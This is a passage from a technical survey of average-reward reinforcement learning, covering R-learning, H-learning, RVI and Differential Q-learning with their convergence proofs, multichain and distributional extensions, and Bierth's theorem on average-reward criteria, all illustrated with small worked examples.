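The second test isolated ramping. The agent has a choice in only one state, where it can enter a short cycle or a longer one that gives more reward per step. The short cycle brings the agent back sooner, so its discounted values climb faster, and for a long time it looks better than it is. Q-learning needed γ = 0.99 to prefer the longer cycle. Over 100 runs, R-learning was about seven times as fast as Q-learning with γ = 0.99 and more than forty times as fast as Q-learning with γ = 0.999.

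The comparison favours R-learning because Schwartz built the second problem to demonstrate ramping and started all values at zero. Q-learning would have had to raise its values much less if they had started near g/(1 − γ), although choosing that starting point requires a rough estimate of the gain. The experiments still show that a high γ can greatly slow learning, even on a tiny problem.

### Singh's variants

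In 1994 Singh took a more systematic route. Singh (1994), in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Average-Payoff Markovian Decision Processes*, started from the equations for the gain and the relative values and derived algorithms that solve them from samples. Some of his algorithms evaluate a fixed policy. They keep one value per state and update it by

h(s) ← h(s) + α · [ r − ĝ + h(s′) − h(s) ],

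which is the temporal-difference update with the gain subtracted. Others look for the best policy, as R-learning does.

One variation estimated the gain as the plain mean of the rewards received, without the correction h(s′) − h(s). This is simpler, and errors in the relative values can't affect it directly, but exploration is a problem. If the toymaker has the best policy but takes the opposite action on a tenth of his steps, the mean over all steps is 1.90. That is what he actually earns, but it is 0.10 below the gain of the best policy.

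Leaving out the exploratory steps makes the plain mean worse. His toy is popular 74 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent without exploration, so the mean reward over the greedy steps alone is 0.744 × 4 − 0.256 × 5 = 1.70. Earlier exploratory steps make the toy unpopular more often, which lowers the rewards on the greedy steps that follow. Schwartz's sample corrects for this by adding the expected improvement in popularity when a greedy step starts from an unpopular toy, and the result is 2 whether the toy is popular or not.

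### Learning a model first

Q-learning and R-learning are *model-free*, meaning they never estimate the transition probabilities. A *model-based* method counts how often each action has led to each next state, uses the frequencies as estimated probabilities, and applies dynamic programming to them. This takes more memory and computation per step but learns more from each sample.

Techniques with an undiscounted criterion existed before R-learning, although Schwartz described it as the first. In 1986 Wheeler and Narendra studied one in which each state has its own simple learning rule, called a *learning automaton*. When the process returns to a state, that state's automaton adjusts its action probabilities according to the average reward collected since the last visit.

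Jalali and Ferguson, who came from control theory, published model-based algorithms in 1989. Their follow-up paper, *Adaptive control of Markov chains with local updates* (1990), treats average cost in finite Markov chains, using estimates of the unknown parameters that converge to the true values with probability one. "Local updates" means that each step changes the relative value of only the current state, whereas ordinary value iteration updates every state. In their 1989 algorithm, the controller chooses the best action under its estimated model, updates the current state's relative value, and keeps the value of one reference state fixed at zero. It estimates the gain separately, by dividing the total reward so far by the number of steps.

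The separate estimate of the gain is important because relative value iteration takes its estimate from the update of the reference state, which can go wrong when the algorithm updates states one at a time. Suppose a process always moves from A to B and from B to C. It returns from C to A with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays in C. It earns 4 in A and nothing elsewhere. A full round takes 4 steps on average, so the gain is 1. With A as the reference, the correct relative values are −3 for B and −2 for C. Starting from zeros, the value of B changes as follows.

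| Round | Full sweeps | One state at a time, gain taken from A | One state at a time, gain fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 | −1 |
| 2 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | −2 | −8 | −2.5 |
| 4 | −3 | 6 | −2.75 |
| 5 | −3.5 | −19 | −2.88 |
| 6 | −2.75 | 25.5 | −2.94 |

Full sweeps converge to −3. If the method updates B and then C, subtracting the latest score of A each time, the errors alternate in sign and grow without limit. Updating one state at a time is safe if the gain is known independently. The survey *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, 1996) identified independent estimation of the gain and the relative values as crucial to the convergence of several such algorithms.

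### H-learning and the guided vehicle

Tadepalli and Ok built on Jalali and Ferguson's algorithm and introduced *H-learning* in 1994. Ok (1994), in *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Automatic Guided Vehicle Scheduling*, tested it on the scheduling of driverless carts that move material around a factory. He chose this task because optimising a schedule by hand for every new situation is difficult. The four methods in the comparison cover all combinations of two design choices:

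| | No model | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward | Q-learning | ARTDP |
| Average reward | R-learning | H-learning |

ARTDP stands for adaptive real-time dynamic programming, a discounted method by Barto, Bradtke and Singh.

At each step, H-learning updates its estimates of the rewards and probabilities and then sets the current state's value to

h(s) ← max over a of { r(s, a) + Σ p(s′|s, a) h(s′) } − ĝ.

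After a greedy action, H-learning also updates ĝ with the sample r + h(s′) − h(s), as in R-learning. Jalali and Ferguson instead use the ratio of total reward to total time, which includes any exploratory steps. Tadepalli and Ok (1998), in *Model-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, found that H-learning converged faster and more robustly than ARTDP on a simulated guided vehicle. The two methods differ in little besides the criterion, so this is a fairer test of average reward against discounting than comparing a model-based method with a model-free one.

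Ok and Tadepalli (1996), in *Auto-Exploratory Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, then removed the need for random actions. Their agent always acts greedily but starts with an estimate of the gain that is much too high. Every reward falls short of this estimate, so the values of visited states drop below those of unvisited ones, and the greedy choice leads the agent to states it hasn't visited.

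A high initial estimate of the gain also makes R-learning explore in a small problem. There are two rooms, and the agent earns 1 for staying in A, 2 for staying in B and 0 for walking between them. With ĝ = 5 and α = 0.2, staying in A gets a value of 0.2 × (1 − 5) = −0.8. Walking still has a value of 0, so the agent walks to B. There it tries staying, then walks back for the same reason. It has tried all four actions in four steps without choosing at random. In the vehicle task, Ok and Tadepalli found that automatic exploration performed better than choosing at random or favouring actions that the agent had tried rarely or not recently. The initial estimate must be above the true gain, however, and a very high one takes longer to correct.

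The basic version of H-learning stores a value for every state and a probability for every possible transition, so it cannot handle large problems. In *Scaling up Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Tadepalli and Ok (1996) replaced both the value table and the transition model with approximations.

Proper and Tadepalli (2006) later applied this line of work to a large simulated delivery problem in *Scaling Model-Based Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Product Delivery*. Four trucks supply five shops from a depot, with a penalty of 0.1 for the fuel used in each move and 5 for each customer who finds an empty shelf. With ten possible locations for each truck and five levels for each shop's stock and each truck's load, there are about 19.5 billion states, and the trucks have up to 6,561 joint actions at each step.

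Proper and Tadepalli approximated the relative value by a sum with one term for each pair of truck and shop. Each term depends only on the truck's position and load and the shop's stock, so the function needs 20 × 250 = 5,000 numbers. They also assigned values to the state just after the trucks act and before customers arrive. The effect of the trucks' actions is then certain, so the agent doesn't need to sum over all the ways customers might behave. They also optimised one truck's action at a time, which required checking about 44 joint actions per step instead of the 385 in a full search.

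Together these changes reduced the time for a million-step run from 148 seconds to 15. The version that assigned values to states after the trucks' actions learned faster than plain H-learning and reached a better average reward. It also beat a fairly sophisticated hand-written rule that sent trucks to the shops likely to run out first. Of these changes, only the simplified search for joint actions approximated the decision itself, and it did not significantly affect the quality of the final policy.

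### Mahadevan's experiments

R-learning did less well when Mahadevan (1994) compared it with Q-learning in *To Discount or Not to Discount in Reinforcement Learning*. His results on a simulated robot were mainly negative for R-learning. His 1996 survey compared the two methods more carefully, varying the learning rates and the amount of exploration on two problems, a grid world in which chance affects the outcome of moves and a simulated robot environment.

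Mahadevan found that R-learning is quite sensitive to the exploration strategy and can fall into *limit cycles*, in which the agent repeats the same loop of behaviour indefinitely although a better policy exists. With careful tuning, however, R-learning performed better than Q-learning in both problems. This partly reverses the 1994 result, but the need for tuning weakens the case for R-learning, whose advertised advantage was having one parameter fewer. R-learning removes γ but adds β, the learning rate for the gain.

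The two rooms show how a limit cycle can arise. A purely greedy agent starts in A with all estimates at zero, α = 0.2 and β = 0.01. If it happens to stay on the first step, the value of staying rises to 0.2 while the value of walking remains 0, so the agent stays forever. Each step adds 0.2 × (1 − ĝ) to the value of staying, which approaches 20 as ĝ climbs slowly from 0 to 1. The agent earns 1 per step, half of what it could earn in B.

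A single random step doesn't solve this. If the agent walks to B at that point, the update lowers the value of walking to 0.2 × (0 − 1 + 0) = −0.2, because the estimated value of B is still 0. The agent has to spend enough time in B to learn that staying there gives a reward of 2, and meanwhile the inflated value of 20 in A can lead it back. How quickly it escapes depends on how often it explores and how long it stays away. Acting greedily too often is also a problem in Q-learning, but there the value of staying in A is bounded by 1/(1 − γ) and doesn't depend on a second estimate that changes with the agent's behaviour.

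In the section *Model-free Learning With Average Reward* of their 1996 survey of reinforcement learning, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore reported that R-learning seemed to have trouble converging in some decision problems. They added that several researchers still preferred it to Q-learning because the average-reward criterion was closer to what they wanted to optimise.

### What researchers could prove

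Howard's policy iteration had long had a convergence proof, and by 1992 Watkins and Dayan had proved that Q-learning converges. Schwartz acknowledged that nobody had proved that R-learning converges, and Singh's control algorithms also came without proofs. Mahadevan's survey lists several average-reward algorithms that provably converge, but they came from control theory and learning automata. Proofs for their gain estimates don't automatically cover R-learning or H-learning, which estimate the gain differently.

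The main obstacle for R-learning is that, without discounting, its updates are not a contraction, so they don't automatically shrink errors. An error in ĝ also affects every value, and the values determine which steps update ĝ and what sample each update uses. An error in either estimate can therefore make the other less accurate.

### Gain-optimal but not bias-optimal

An algorithm that converges to the best gain may still settle on the wrong policy among those that share it. Schwartz claimed that R-learning finds *T-optimal* policies, his term for bias-optimal policies. Mahadevan concluded that it does not, and that although several algorithms provably find policies with the best gain, none of them can reliably pick out the bias-optimal ones.

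To see why, suppose an agent at home can choose between two loans. The small one pays 5 now and costs 5 at the next step, and the large one pays 10 now and costs 10 at the next step. Either way, the agent then returns home and chooses again. Both policies have a gain of 0. Starting from home, the running total alternates between 5 and 0 with the small loan and between 10 and 0 with the large one, so the biases are 2.5 and 5, and the large loan is bias-optimal.

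The relative action values don't show this difference. The state after the small loan is worth 5 less than home, so taking the small loan has a value of 5 − 5 = 0 relative to home. For the large loan it is 10 − 10 = 0. If R-learning converges, the two loans tie, and the remaining noise in the estimates determines which one the agent takes. More data can't help, because the two choices have equal value in the optimality equation.

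Mahadevan responded in the same year with a model-based algorithm that solves two nested equations. It uses the first, the optimality equation for the gain, to find the actions that are tied for best, and the second, the next in Veinott's series, to choose among them. He tested it on a queue in which the agent decides whether to admit each arriving customer, and it used the queue much more efficiently than a method that optimised only the gain. The second equation adds another table of values to learn, and ties are again hard to recognise from noisy data.

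## Learning algorithms with convergence proofs

A problem with a single state and a single action is enough to show why it was hard to prove that methods like R-learning converge. Suppose the agent receives a noisy reward r with mean g at every step. Discounted Q-learning updates its only value by

Q ← Q + α(r + γQ − Q).

With discounting, if Q is 1 too high, the expected update lowers it by α(1 − γ), so errors shrink. Without discounting, and with the gain subtracted, the Q terms in the bracket cancel and the update is Q ← Q + α(r − g). Nothing then corrects an error in Q, and noise moves it around until the shrinking step sizes bring it to rest. This is harmless because any constant is a correct relative value here. An error in the gain is more serious, because if the estimate of g is 0.1 too low, Q rises by 0.1α per step on average, without limit.

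In larger problems too, an undiscounted sweep leaves the difference between two value tables unchanged if they differ by the same constant everywhere. The update is *non-expansive*, meaning that it never moves two tables further apart but may not bring them closer together. Adding a constant to every entry of a solution gives another solution, so the solutions form at least a line, and a convergence proof has to show that the estimates don't drift along this line forever.

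### RVI Q-learning

Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar solved this problem in 2001. Their algorithm, *RVI Q-learning*, takes its name and its main idea from relative value iteration, which subtracts the same number from all values to stop them from growing. After action a in state s, with reward r and next state s′, the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r − f(Q) + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

The *reference function* f turns the table into one number, the estimate of the gain. It can be the value of one fixed state-action pair, or the largest, smallest or mean value in the table. The main requirement is that adding c to every entry raises f(Q) by c. If all values are too high by c, each update then subtracts c too much, which lowers the values again. In the one-state problem f(Q) is Q, and the update becomes Q ← Q + α(r − Q), a running mean of the rewards.

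The algorithm converges to the point on the line of solutions where f(Q) equals the best gain, so the choice of f determines which solution it reaches. For Howard's toymaker, whose best gain is 2, the limits are as follows.

| Reference function | Popular, advertising | Popular, no advertising | Unpopular, research | Unpopular, no research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of research | 12 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
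| Mean value | 7.5 | 6.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| Largest value | 2 | 1 | −8 | −9 |

The differences between entries are the same in every row, so all three tables recommend the same policy.

The 2001 proof covers unichain problems in which at least one state is recurrent under every stationary policy. Some simple problems fail this extra condition. Suppose there are three rooms and the agent must always walk to one of the other two. Under any deterministic policy, the agent ends up in the same loop wherever it starts, so the problem is unichain. But the agent can avoid any one room by going back and forth between the other two.

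Discounted Q-learning converges under almost any order of updates as long as every state-action pair is updated infinitely often. The proof for RVI Q-learning also requires each pair's share of the updates to stay above some positive level, and the step size for a pair must depend on how many updates that pair has had. If the k-th update of a pair uses a step size of 1/k, the pair's step sizes between times n and 2n add up to about 0.69, whether it gets half of all updates or one in a hundred. All values therefore move at the same pace, and the algorithm behaves on average like a method that sweeps through the whole table. Without such conditions, updating one state at a time can fail, as it did on the three-state chain.

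### Differential Q-learning

*Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2020) introduced a variant, *Differential Q-learning*, that does not require choosing a reference function. Like R-learning, it stores the gain estimate ĝ separately, and it updates both ĝ and the table with the same temporal-difference error δ.

| | RVI Q-learning | Differential Q-learning |
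|---|---|---|
| Error δ | r − f(Q) + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) | r − ĝ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) |
| Value update | Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ | Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ |
| Gain estimate | f(Q), computed from the table | ĝ ← ĝ + ηαδ |
| Chain structure in the original proof | Unichain, with a state that is recurrent under every policy | Weakly communicating, with solutions unique up to a constant |

The new parameter η sets how fast ĝ changes relative to the values. Unlike R-learning, which updates ĝ only after greedy actions, Differential Q-learning can update it after every action, because it compares the outcome with the value of the action taken instead of the best value in the state. At the correct values, the toymaker's expected error for not advertising is 6 − 2 + 0.5 × 10 − 9 = 0.

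The proof uses a short observation. Every change in ĝ is η times the change in some entry of the table, so at all times

ĝ = η · (sum of all values) + a constant fixed at the start.

Differential Q-learning is therefore RVI Q-learning with this particular f. Adding c to every entry raises f by η times the number of pairs times c, so Wan, Naik and Sutton had to relax the original requirement on f to allow any positive multiple of c. By the formula, if everything starts at zero, the toymaker's values must add up to 2/η. The value of advertising a popular toy settles at 6 with η = 1 and at 55.5 with η = 0.01, so a small η brings back part of the slow climb that Schwartz called ramping.

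### More than a line of solutions

Both original proofs assume that the solutions form a single line. This assumption fails in the two-room problem, where staying earns 2 and walking earns 0. The value x of staying in A and the value y of staying in B can differ by any amount up to 2, so the solutions form a strip.

Wan, Yu and Sutton proved in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* that RVI Q-learning still works. With probability one, the table approaches the set of solutions for which f(Q) equals the best gain. This set is bounded and connected, and has one degree of freedom fewer than the set of all solutions. If f is the mean, the set is the segment x + y = 6 with x between 2 and 4. If f is the largest value, the set is L-shaped, with one of x and y equal to 2 and the other anywhere from 0 to 2. The values may keep moving within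 such a set, but from some finite time on, every greedy policy has the best gain.

The solutions have this extra freedom when an optimal policy can stay in either of two separate groups of states, and going back and forth between them lowers the average reward. If walking between the rooms also earned 2, the solutions would form a line again. Many real problems have several groups of states that are equally good to stay in, so this extension matters more than removing the condition about a common recurrent state. The same proof also covers agents that choose among multi-step skills, such as a robot that selects "grasp" or "place" instead of individual joint movements.

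Under stricter conditions on the data, the table converges to a single solution in each run. Yu and Heidt describe one choice of step size, 1/(Ak) for the k-th update, where A must be above 6 if f is the largest value. The solution depends on chance, so two runs can end with different relative values.

These theorems don't give a rate of convergence. Bravo and Cominetti, using only the fact that the update is non-expansive, bounded the error after n sweeps at roughly n^(−1/6), or about n^(−1/10) when the noise grows with the values. At the slower rate, reducing the error tenfold takes ten billion times as many sweeps. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning*, proved a much faster rate for weakly communicating problems. They measure the error by the *residual*, which is how unevenly one exact sweep would change the entries of the table. The mean squared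 residual falls like 1/n, so reducing the residual tenfold takes about a hundred times as many sweeps.

Their proof relies on *linear regularity*, which means that the distance from the table to the nearest solution is at most a fixed multiple of the residual. A table that a sweep barely changes is therefore close to a solution. Earlier work had reached a comparable rate only by assuming some form of contraction. The policy improves faster than the values do, because there are finitely many deterministic stationary policies and so the greedy policy's loss in gain is either zero or at least some minimum Δ. Since the loss is also at most the residual, it is at most the squared residual divided by Δ, and its expected value falls like 1/n.

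The constants are very large, as is common with such bounds. For the two-room problem with rewards rescaled to 1 and 0, the main factor in the bound of Kar and colleagues is already about two million. The result also applies only to the version that updates every state-action pair at every step from a simulator, so it doesn't give a rate for an agent learning from a single run.

### Multichain problems

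RVI Q-learning subtracts the same number everywhere, so it can't handle problems where the best gain depends on the state. The robot on the slope can earn 2 per step at the top and 1 at the bottom, and no single f(Q) equals both. Yu and Heidt get around this by splitting the problem into parts that each have a constant best gain. Their basic algorithm has four phases, and the last three run concurrently:

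1. Split the states into communicating classes, within which the agent can move around freely, and transient states, where it can't remain under any policy.
2. Run RVI Q-learning separately in each class, using only actions that can't leave it. This estimates the best gain from staying there.
3. Treat each class as a single state and decide whether to stop there or leave. Stopping pays the class's estimated gain once, and all other actions pay nothing.
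4. Translate the result into a policy. In a class where stopping is best, use the policy from phase 2. Otherwise, go to the chosen exit and leave.

The split uses a method that Bather developed in 1973. It first finds the classes that no action can leave, along with the states from which every policy ends up in one of them. It then sets these aside, forbids all actions that could lead to them, and repeats the search on the remaining states. For the robot, the method finds the bottom first. Once "go down" is forbidden, the top is a class of its own, with "go down" as its exit.

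Phase 3 is an *optimal stopping problem*. The robot can stop at the top for 2 or go down and stop for 1, so it stays at the top. Suppose it could also jump, landing on a ledge worth 4 per step with probability 0.6 and at the bottom otherwise. Jumping would be worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8, and the algorithm would choose it, although any one run would average either 4 or 1. Ordinary Q-learning without discounting solves this stopping problem because the process eventually stops whatever the agent does. Every exit can lead to a class that the split found earlier, and the classes found first have no exits.

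Yu and Heidt prove that the gain estimates converge to the best gain from every state, and that the policy has the best gain from some finite time on. The algorithm doesn't detect when that time has come.

The agent needs to know the *transition graph*, which lists the states that each action can lead to, but it doesn't need to know any probabilities. Without the graph, the agent can't tell an exit from a harmless action except by trying it, and by then it may be unable to return. Yu and Heidt point out that a simulator's code often reveals the possible next states even when their probabilities are hard to compute. They also suggest learning the graph through exploration, but that is much less attractive for an agent with only one run, and they acknowledge that a single run may not provide data from all the relevant parts of the problem.

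Even very rare transitions can affect the gain. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, 2026) gives an example in which a state with reward 0 leads to a permanent reward of 1 with probability ε per step. The state's gain is 1 for every positive ε and 0 if ε is zero. Leaving a one-in-a-million transition out of the graph can therefore change the computed gain from 1 to 0.

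The basic algorithm can also lose a lot of reward on the way to a good class, because phase 3 considers only the gains and phase 4 may take the shortest route to the exit. In one of Yu and Heidt's examples, the direct route has a reward of −K, while a route one step longer earns 2 in total. Both have the same gain, so the algorithm may take the direct route however large K is. Yu and Heidt propose two extensions. One approximately solves the nested optimality equations for the whole problem. The other looks for policies close to bias-optimal, using discounted Q-learning with each state's estimated gain subtracted from the reward.

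The experiments tested all three algorithms on 100 randomly generated problems with 20 to 147 states. In 77 of them, the best gain depended on the starting state. The basic algorithm's policy reached the best gain from about 96 percent of states, and the near-bias-optimal version came close to that share. The version that solves the nested equations did slightly worse on gain but collected the most reward before settling. On one problem, the basic algorithm's average reward before settling was about −1,380, while both extensions stayed close to the bias-optimal benchmark. These results are preliminary. The test problems were built from the same kind of decomposition that the algorithms use, and every sweep updated every state-action pair, so the experiments provide little evidence about learning from a single run.

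### Neural networks and other approximations

All of these algorithms need a table, so they don't scale to large problems. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved an early convergence result for approximate values in 1999. Their agent follows a fixed policy, estimates the gain by the running mean of its rewards, and represents the relative value of a state as a weighted sum of given features. It adjusts the weights using the temporal-difference error. The proof requires that no weighted sum of the features be the same nonzero constant in every state, because otherwise the weights could drift along the line of solutions.

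In a later comparison (2002), they showed that discounted temporal-difference learning approaches the same relative values as γ goes to 1. They suggested that some of the advantages experiments had found for average reward came from poor scaling of the constant feature in the discounted method. This caution reasonably applies to the newer experiments too, since changing the criterion often changes the scale of the values.

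Their proof applies to evaluating a policy from data generated by that same policy. Q-learning evaluates the greedy policy while the agent follows a different one, and Wan, Yu and Sutton warn that RVI Q-learning may lose its convergence guarantee when it uses approximation. Most deep average-reward methods are instead *actor-critic* methods, in which one neural network chooses actions and another estimates their values.

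These methods improve the policy in small steps because the agent only has data from the old policy, which can give a poor estimate of the effect of a large change. By Howard's formula, the change in gain is the improvement in each state, weighted by the share of time that the new policy spends there, but the agent has to use the old policy's shares. In the maintenance problem, an owner who never trades always has a Poor machine, and the relative values give an improvement of 9,000 a week for trading it in. Weighting by the old shares predicts that trading in every worn machine will reduce the weekly cost from 2,000 to −7,000, when the true cost is 1,100.

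*Trust-region* methods therefore limit how far the policy can move in one update. The guarantee behind the discounted version contains a penalty proportional to 1/(1 − γ), so the guarantee becomes useless as γ approaches 1. Zhang and Ross (2021) derived a bound for average reward whose penalty depends on how long the process takes to reach typical states. Their algorithm, ATRPO, clearly outperformed its discounted counterpart on the hardest of the simulated robots they tested.

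*Soft actor-critic* methods learn from stored experience and reward the agent for keeping its actions somewhat random. Hisaki and Ono (2024) combined this approach with RVI Q-learning in RVI-SAC. A network has no table to average over, so they estimate f(Q) from sampled data and smooth it over time. Their test robots can fall over, which would normally end the task. To make it continuing, they reset the robot and penalize the fall, and the algorithm adjusts the size of the penalty automatically. RVI-SAC performed about as well as existing methods on simulated locomotion tasks, which shows that average reward is practical there but not that it is better.

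Naik, Wan, Tomar and Sutton proposed *reward centering* in 2024. It keeps the discount factor but subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward, which removes the large term g/(1 − γ) from the discounted values. With γ = 0.999, the ambitious toymaker's two values are about 2,002 and 1,992. A network with a 1 percent error is off by about 20, twice the difference to be detected. After centering, the values are about 2 and −8, so a 1 percent error is less than 0.1.

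The average can be estimated with a running mean of the rewards or updated using the temporal-difference error, as in Differential Q-learning. The second method also works when the data come from another policy. An error in the estimate matters much less than in the undiscounted case, because an error of e shifts every value by the same finite amount, e/(1 − γ). In the 2024 experiments, centering helped at commonly used discount factors and helped more as γ approached 1. Adding a constant to all rewards made standard methods much worse but did not affect the centered ones.

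Centering with a single average removes the large term only if the gain is the same in every state. For the robot on the slope, subtracting 2 leaves values of about −1/(1 − γ) at the bottom. Yu and Heidt's near-bias-optimal algorithm therefore subtracts a separate gain for each state.

### Learning the distribution of rewards

Gain and bias are both expected values, so they contain no information about risk. *Distributional reinforcement learning* estimates the whole probability distribution of the total reward. This is well established for discounted reward, but without discounting the distribution may not converge, even after subtracting the gain at each step. Suppose a fair coin flip at each step sets the reward to 0 or 1. The gain is 0.5 and the bias is 0, but after T steps the total reward minus 0.5T has a standard deviation of 0.5√T, which grows without bound.

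Kaya, Pourghani and colleagues (2026), in *Quotient-Categorical Representations for Bellman-Compatible Average-Reward Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by stopping the process at random. The process continues after each step with probability γ, and the distribution of the excess accumulated before it stops is well defined. For the coin with γ = 0.99, the process lasts 100 steps on average and the excess has a standard deviation of 5.

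The learning algorithm works without random stopping. It stores one distribution per state as probabilities on a fixed grid of values from −M to M. As with relative values, two sets of distributions count as the same if they differ only by a common shift. After each step, the algorithm shifts the next state's distribution by the reward minus the estimated gain and moves the current state's distribution a little towards the result. Probability that lands beyond the grid goes to the nearest endpoint. The update is non-expansive, and Kaya and colleagues prove that it converges with probability one, even when the agent learns the gain at the same time from a single run. The proof assumes a fixed policy whose chain is aperiodic and has all states in a single recurrent class.

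The means of the learned distributions equal the relative values, apart from an error caused by cutting off the distributions at ±M. The method also provides information about the tails, such as the *conditional value at risk*, the average over a given fraction of the worst outcomes. The tails can differ greatly between two states with the same relative value.

However, the distributions have a clear meaning only for a γ below 1. For the coin, the update without random stopping settles on a uniform distribution over the whole grid, whatever the grid's size. The standard deviation of this distribution is about 5.9 if M is 10 and about 58 if M is 100, so a measure of risk computed from it mostly reflects the designer's choice of M. Kaya and colleagues bound the error for the randomly stopped version, which is safer for measuring risk. Rojas and Lee had earlier instead studied the long-run distribution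 of the reward per step, which for the coin is an even chance of 0 or 1.

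## When expectation and time limit can be swapped

For some policies, taking the expectation of the average reward before the time limit gives a different value from taking the limit along each run first. Even when the two values are equal, there may be no run with that long-run average reward.

### Four criteria

Write A_T = (R₁ + … + R_T)/T for the running average of one run after T steps. This average may never settle, so a criterion that covers all policies uses the lower limit (lim inf) or the upper limit (lim sup), which is the highest value that A_T keeps getting arbitrarily close to. Either limit can stand outside or inside the expectation:

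| | Expectation first, then the limit | Limit first, then the expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | lim inf E[A_T] | E[lim inf A_T] |
| Upper limit | lim sup E[A_T] | E[lim sup A_T] |

If the rewards stay between two fixed bounds, the four values always come in the same order:

E[lim inf A_T] ≤ lim inf E[A_T] ≤ lim sup E[A_T] ≤ E[lim sup A_T].

To prove the left inequality, let m_T be the infimum of the running averages A_t over all t ≥ T. Each of these averages is at least m_T, so each E[A_t] is at least E[m_T], and therefore lim inf E[A_T] is at least E[m_T]. As T grows, m_T never decreases and converges to lim inf A_T. Because the rewards are bounded, E[m_T] then converges to E[lim inf A_T]. The middle inequality holds because the lower limit of a sequence never exceeds its upper limit. The right inequality follows from applying the left one to the rewards with their signs reversed.

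For a stationary policy in a finite problem, all four values are equal. The states form a finite Markov chain, in which the running average converges on almost every run, a standard fact that Baier and colleagues restate in *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025). The two ends of the inequality are then equal, so the two values between them must be equal too. The gain that Howard's method computes is therefore also the expected value of the long-run average along a single run.

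### A policy that separates them

If a policy changes with time, its running average reward may not converge. Suppose there is one state, and at each step the agent chooses a reward of 1 or 0. It takes 1 for one step, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four, 0 for the next eight, and so on. After 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 steps, the running average is 1, 1/3, 5/7, 1/3, 21/31 and 1/3. It is exactly 1/3 at the end of every block of zeros and approaches 2/3 at the ends of the blocks of ones.

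The mirror image of this schedule swaps its 0s and 1s, so its running average also swings between 1/3 and 2/3. If the agent tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between the two schedules, its expected reward at every step is 1/2, because one schedule gives 1 and the other gives 0. The expected average is therefore 1/2 for every T, even though the running average doesn't converge in any run.

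| Policy | E[lim inf] | lim inf E | lim sup E | E[lim sup] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule, no coin | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Fair coin between the schedules | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Coin that picks the original with probability 3/4 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 7/12 | 2/3 |
| Always take 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the biased coin, all four values differ.

### Bierth's theorem

Always taking 1 earns 1 by every criterion, so there is no reward-based reason to follow these schedules. Bierth (1987), in *An expected average reward criterion*, proved a similar result for all problems with finitely many states and bounded rewards. The best achievable value from each state is the same under all four criteria, and a stationary policy that is optimal under one is optimal under all. The "expected average" in Bierth's title has the limit inside the expectation, unlike the usual criterion, which has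 the limit outside and which he calls the "average expected" reward.

With finitely many actions, there is a short proof for problems where the best average g is the same from every state. Let h be a solution of the optimality equation, and assume that each action has a fixed reward in each state. Take any policy, even one that uses the entire history. Whatever action a it chooses in state s, the optimality equation implies

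r(s, a) ≤ g + h(s) − Σ p(s′|s, a) h(s′).

The sum is the expected value of h at the next state. Replace it by the value of h at the state that actually comes next, and call the difference noise. When these inequalities are added up over T steps, most of the h terms cancel, which leaves

R₁ + … + R_T ≤ T·g + h(first state) − h(last state) + noise₁ + … + noise_T.

After dividing by T, the two h terms go to zero as T grows, because h is bounded when there are finitely many states. Each noise term is bounded and has mean zero whatever happened before, so the noise total grows roughly like √T and its average goes to zero with probability one. Sums of this kind are called martingales, and Bierth's proof also uses their theory. So under every policy, almost every run has lim sup A_T ≤ g. The largest of the four values is therefore at most g, and the stationary policy from Howard's method attains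 g under all four.

If the best average g(s) depends on the state, each run's average is, by a similar argument, at most the value g converges to along that run. No action can raise g on average, so the expected value of that bound is at most g at the starting state, though the averages of individual runs can be well above or below that value.

Bierth allows any set of actions, so a good policy may have to depend on the time step. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks permanently. At each step, its operator chooses a level of care n = 1, 2, 3, …, and the machine breaks with probability 1/n. Under any stationary policy it eventually breaks, so the average reward is 0. If the operator instead starts with n = 200 and doubles it at every step, the probability that the machine ever breaks is at most 1/200 + 1/400 + … = 1/100, so the expected average reward is at least 0.99.

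Bierth proved that some policy depending only on the state and the date always comes as close as one likes to the best value. A stationary policy can do this if, roughly speaking, every sequence of actions has a limit that is itself an available action. In the machine example, that limit would be perfect care, with no risk at all. Feinberg and Park (1994), in *Finite state Markov decision models with average reward criteria*, later showed that nearly optimal strategies exist even if the controller knows only part of the past, as long as what the controller knows is different at every step, so a clock is enough for the machine's operator.

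The theorem fails with infinitely many states. Suppose the state includes the date and the chosen schedule, and there are no choices to make, so the rewards follow the biased-coin schedules. There is then only one policy, so its values, 1/3, 5/12, 7/12 and 2/3, are the optimal ones. Yu (2021), in *Average-Cost Optimality Results for Borel-Space Markov Decision Processes with Universally Measurable Policies*, notes that the optimal values can all be different in infinite problems. She also studies two stricter criteria, which take the best or worst stretch of n steps anywhere in the future before letting n grow. For the original schedule, they give 0 and 1 instead of 1/3 and 2/3, because it contains arbitrarily long blocks of zeros and of ones.

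### Equal values, unequal runs

Bierth's theorem is about values, which are expectations over runs, and a single run may not achieve them. Suppose an agent chooses once between a certain reward of 4 per step and a fair coin toss that leads to either 10 per step or 0 per step forever. Every run has a well-defined average, so the order of expectation and limit makes no difference. All four criteria give the coin toss a value of 5 and prefer it to the certain 4, even though half of its runs average 0 and none averages 5.

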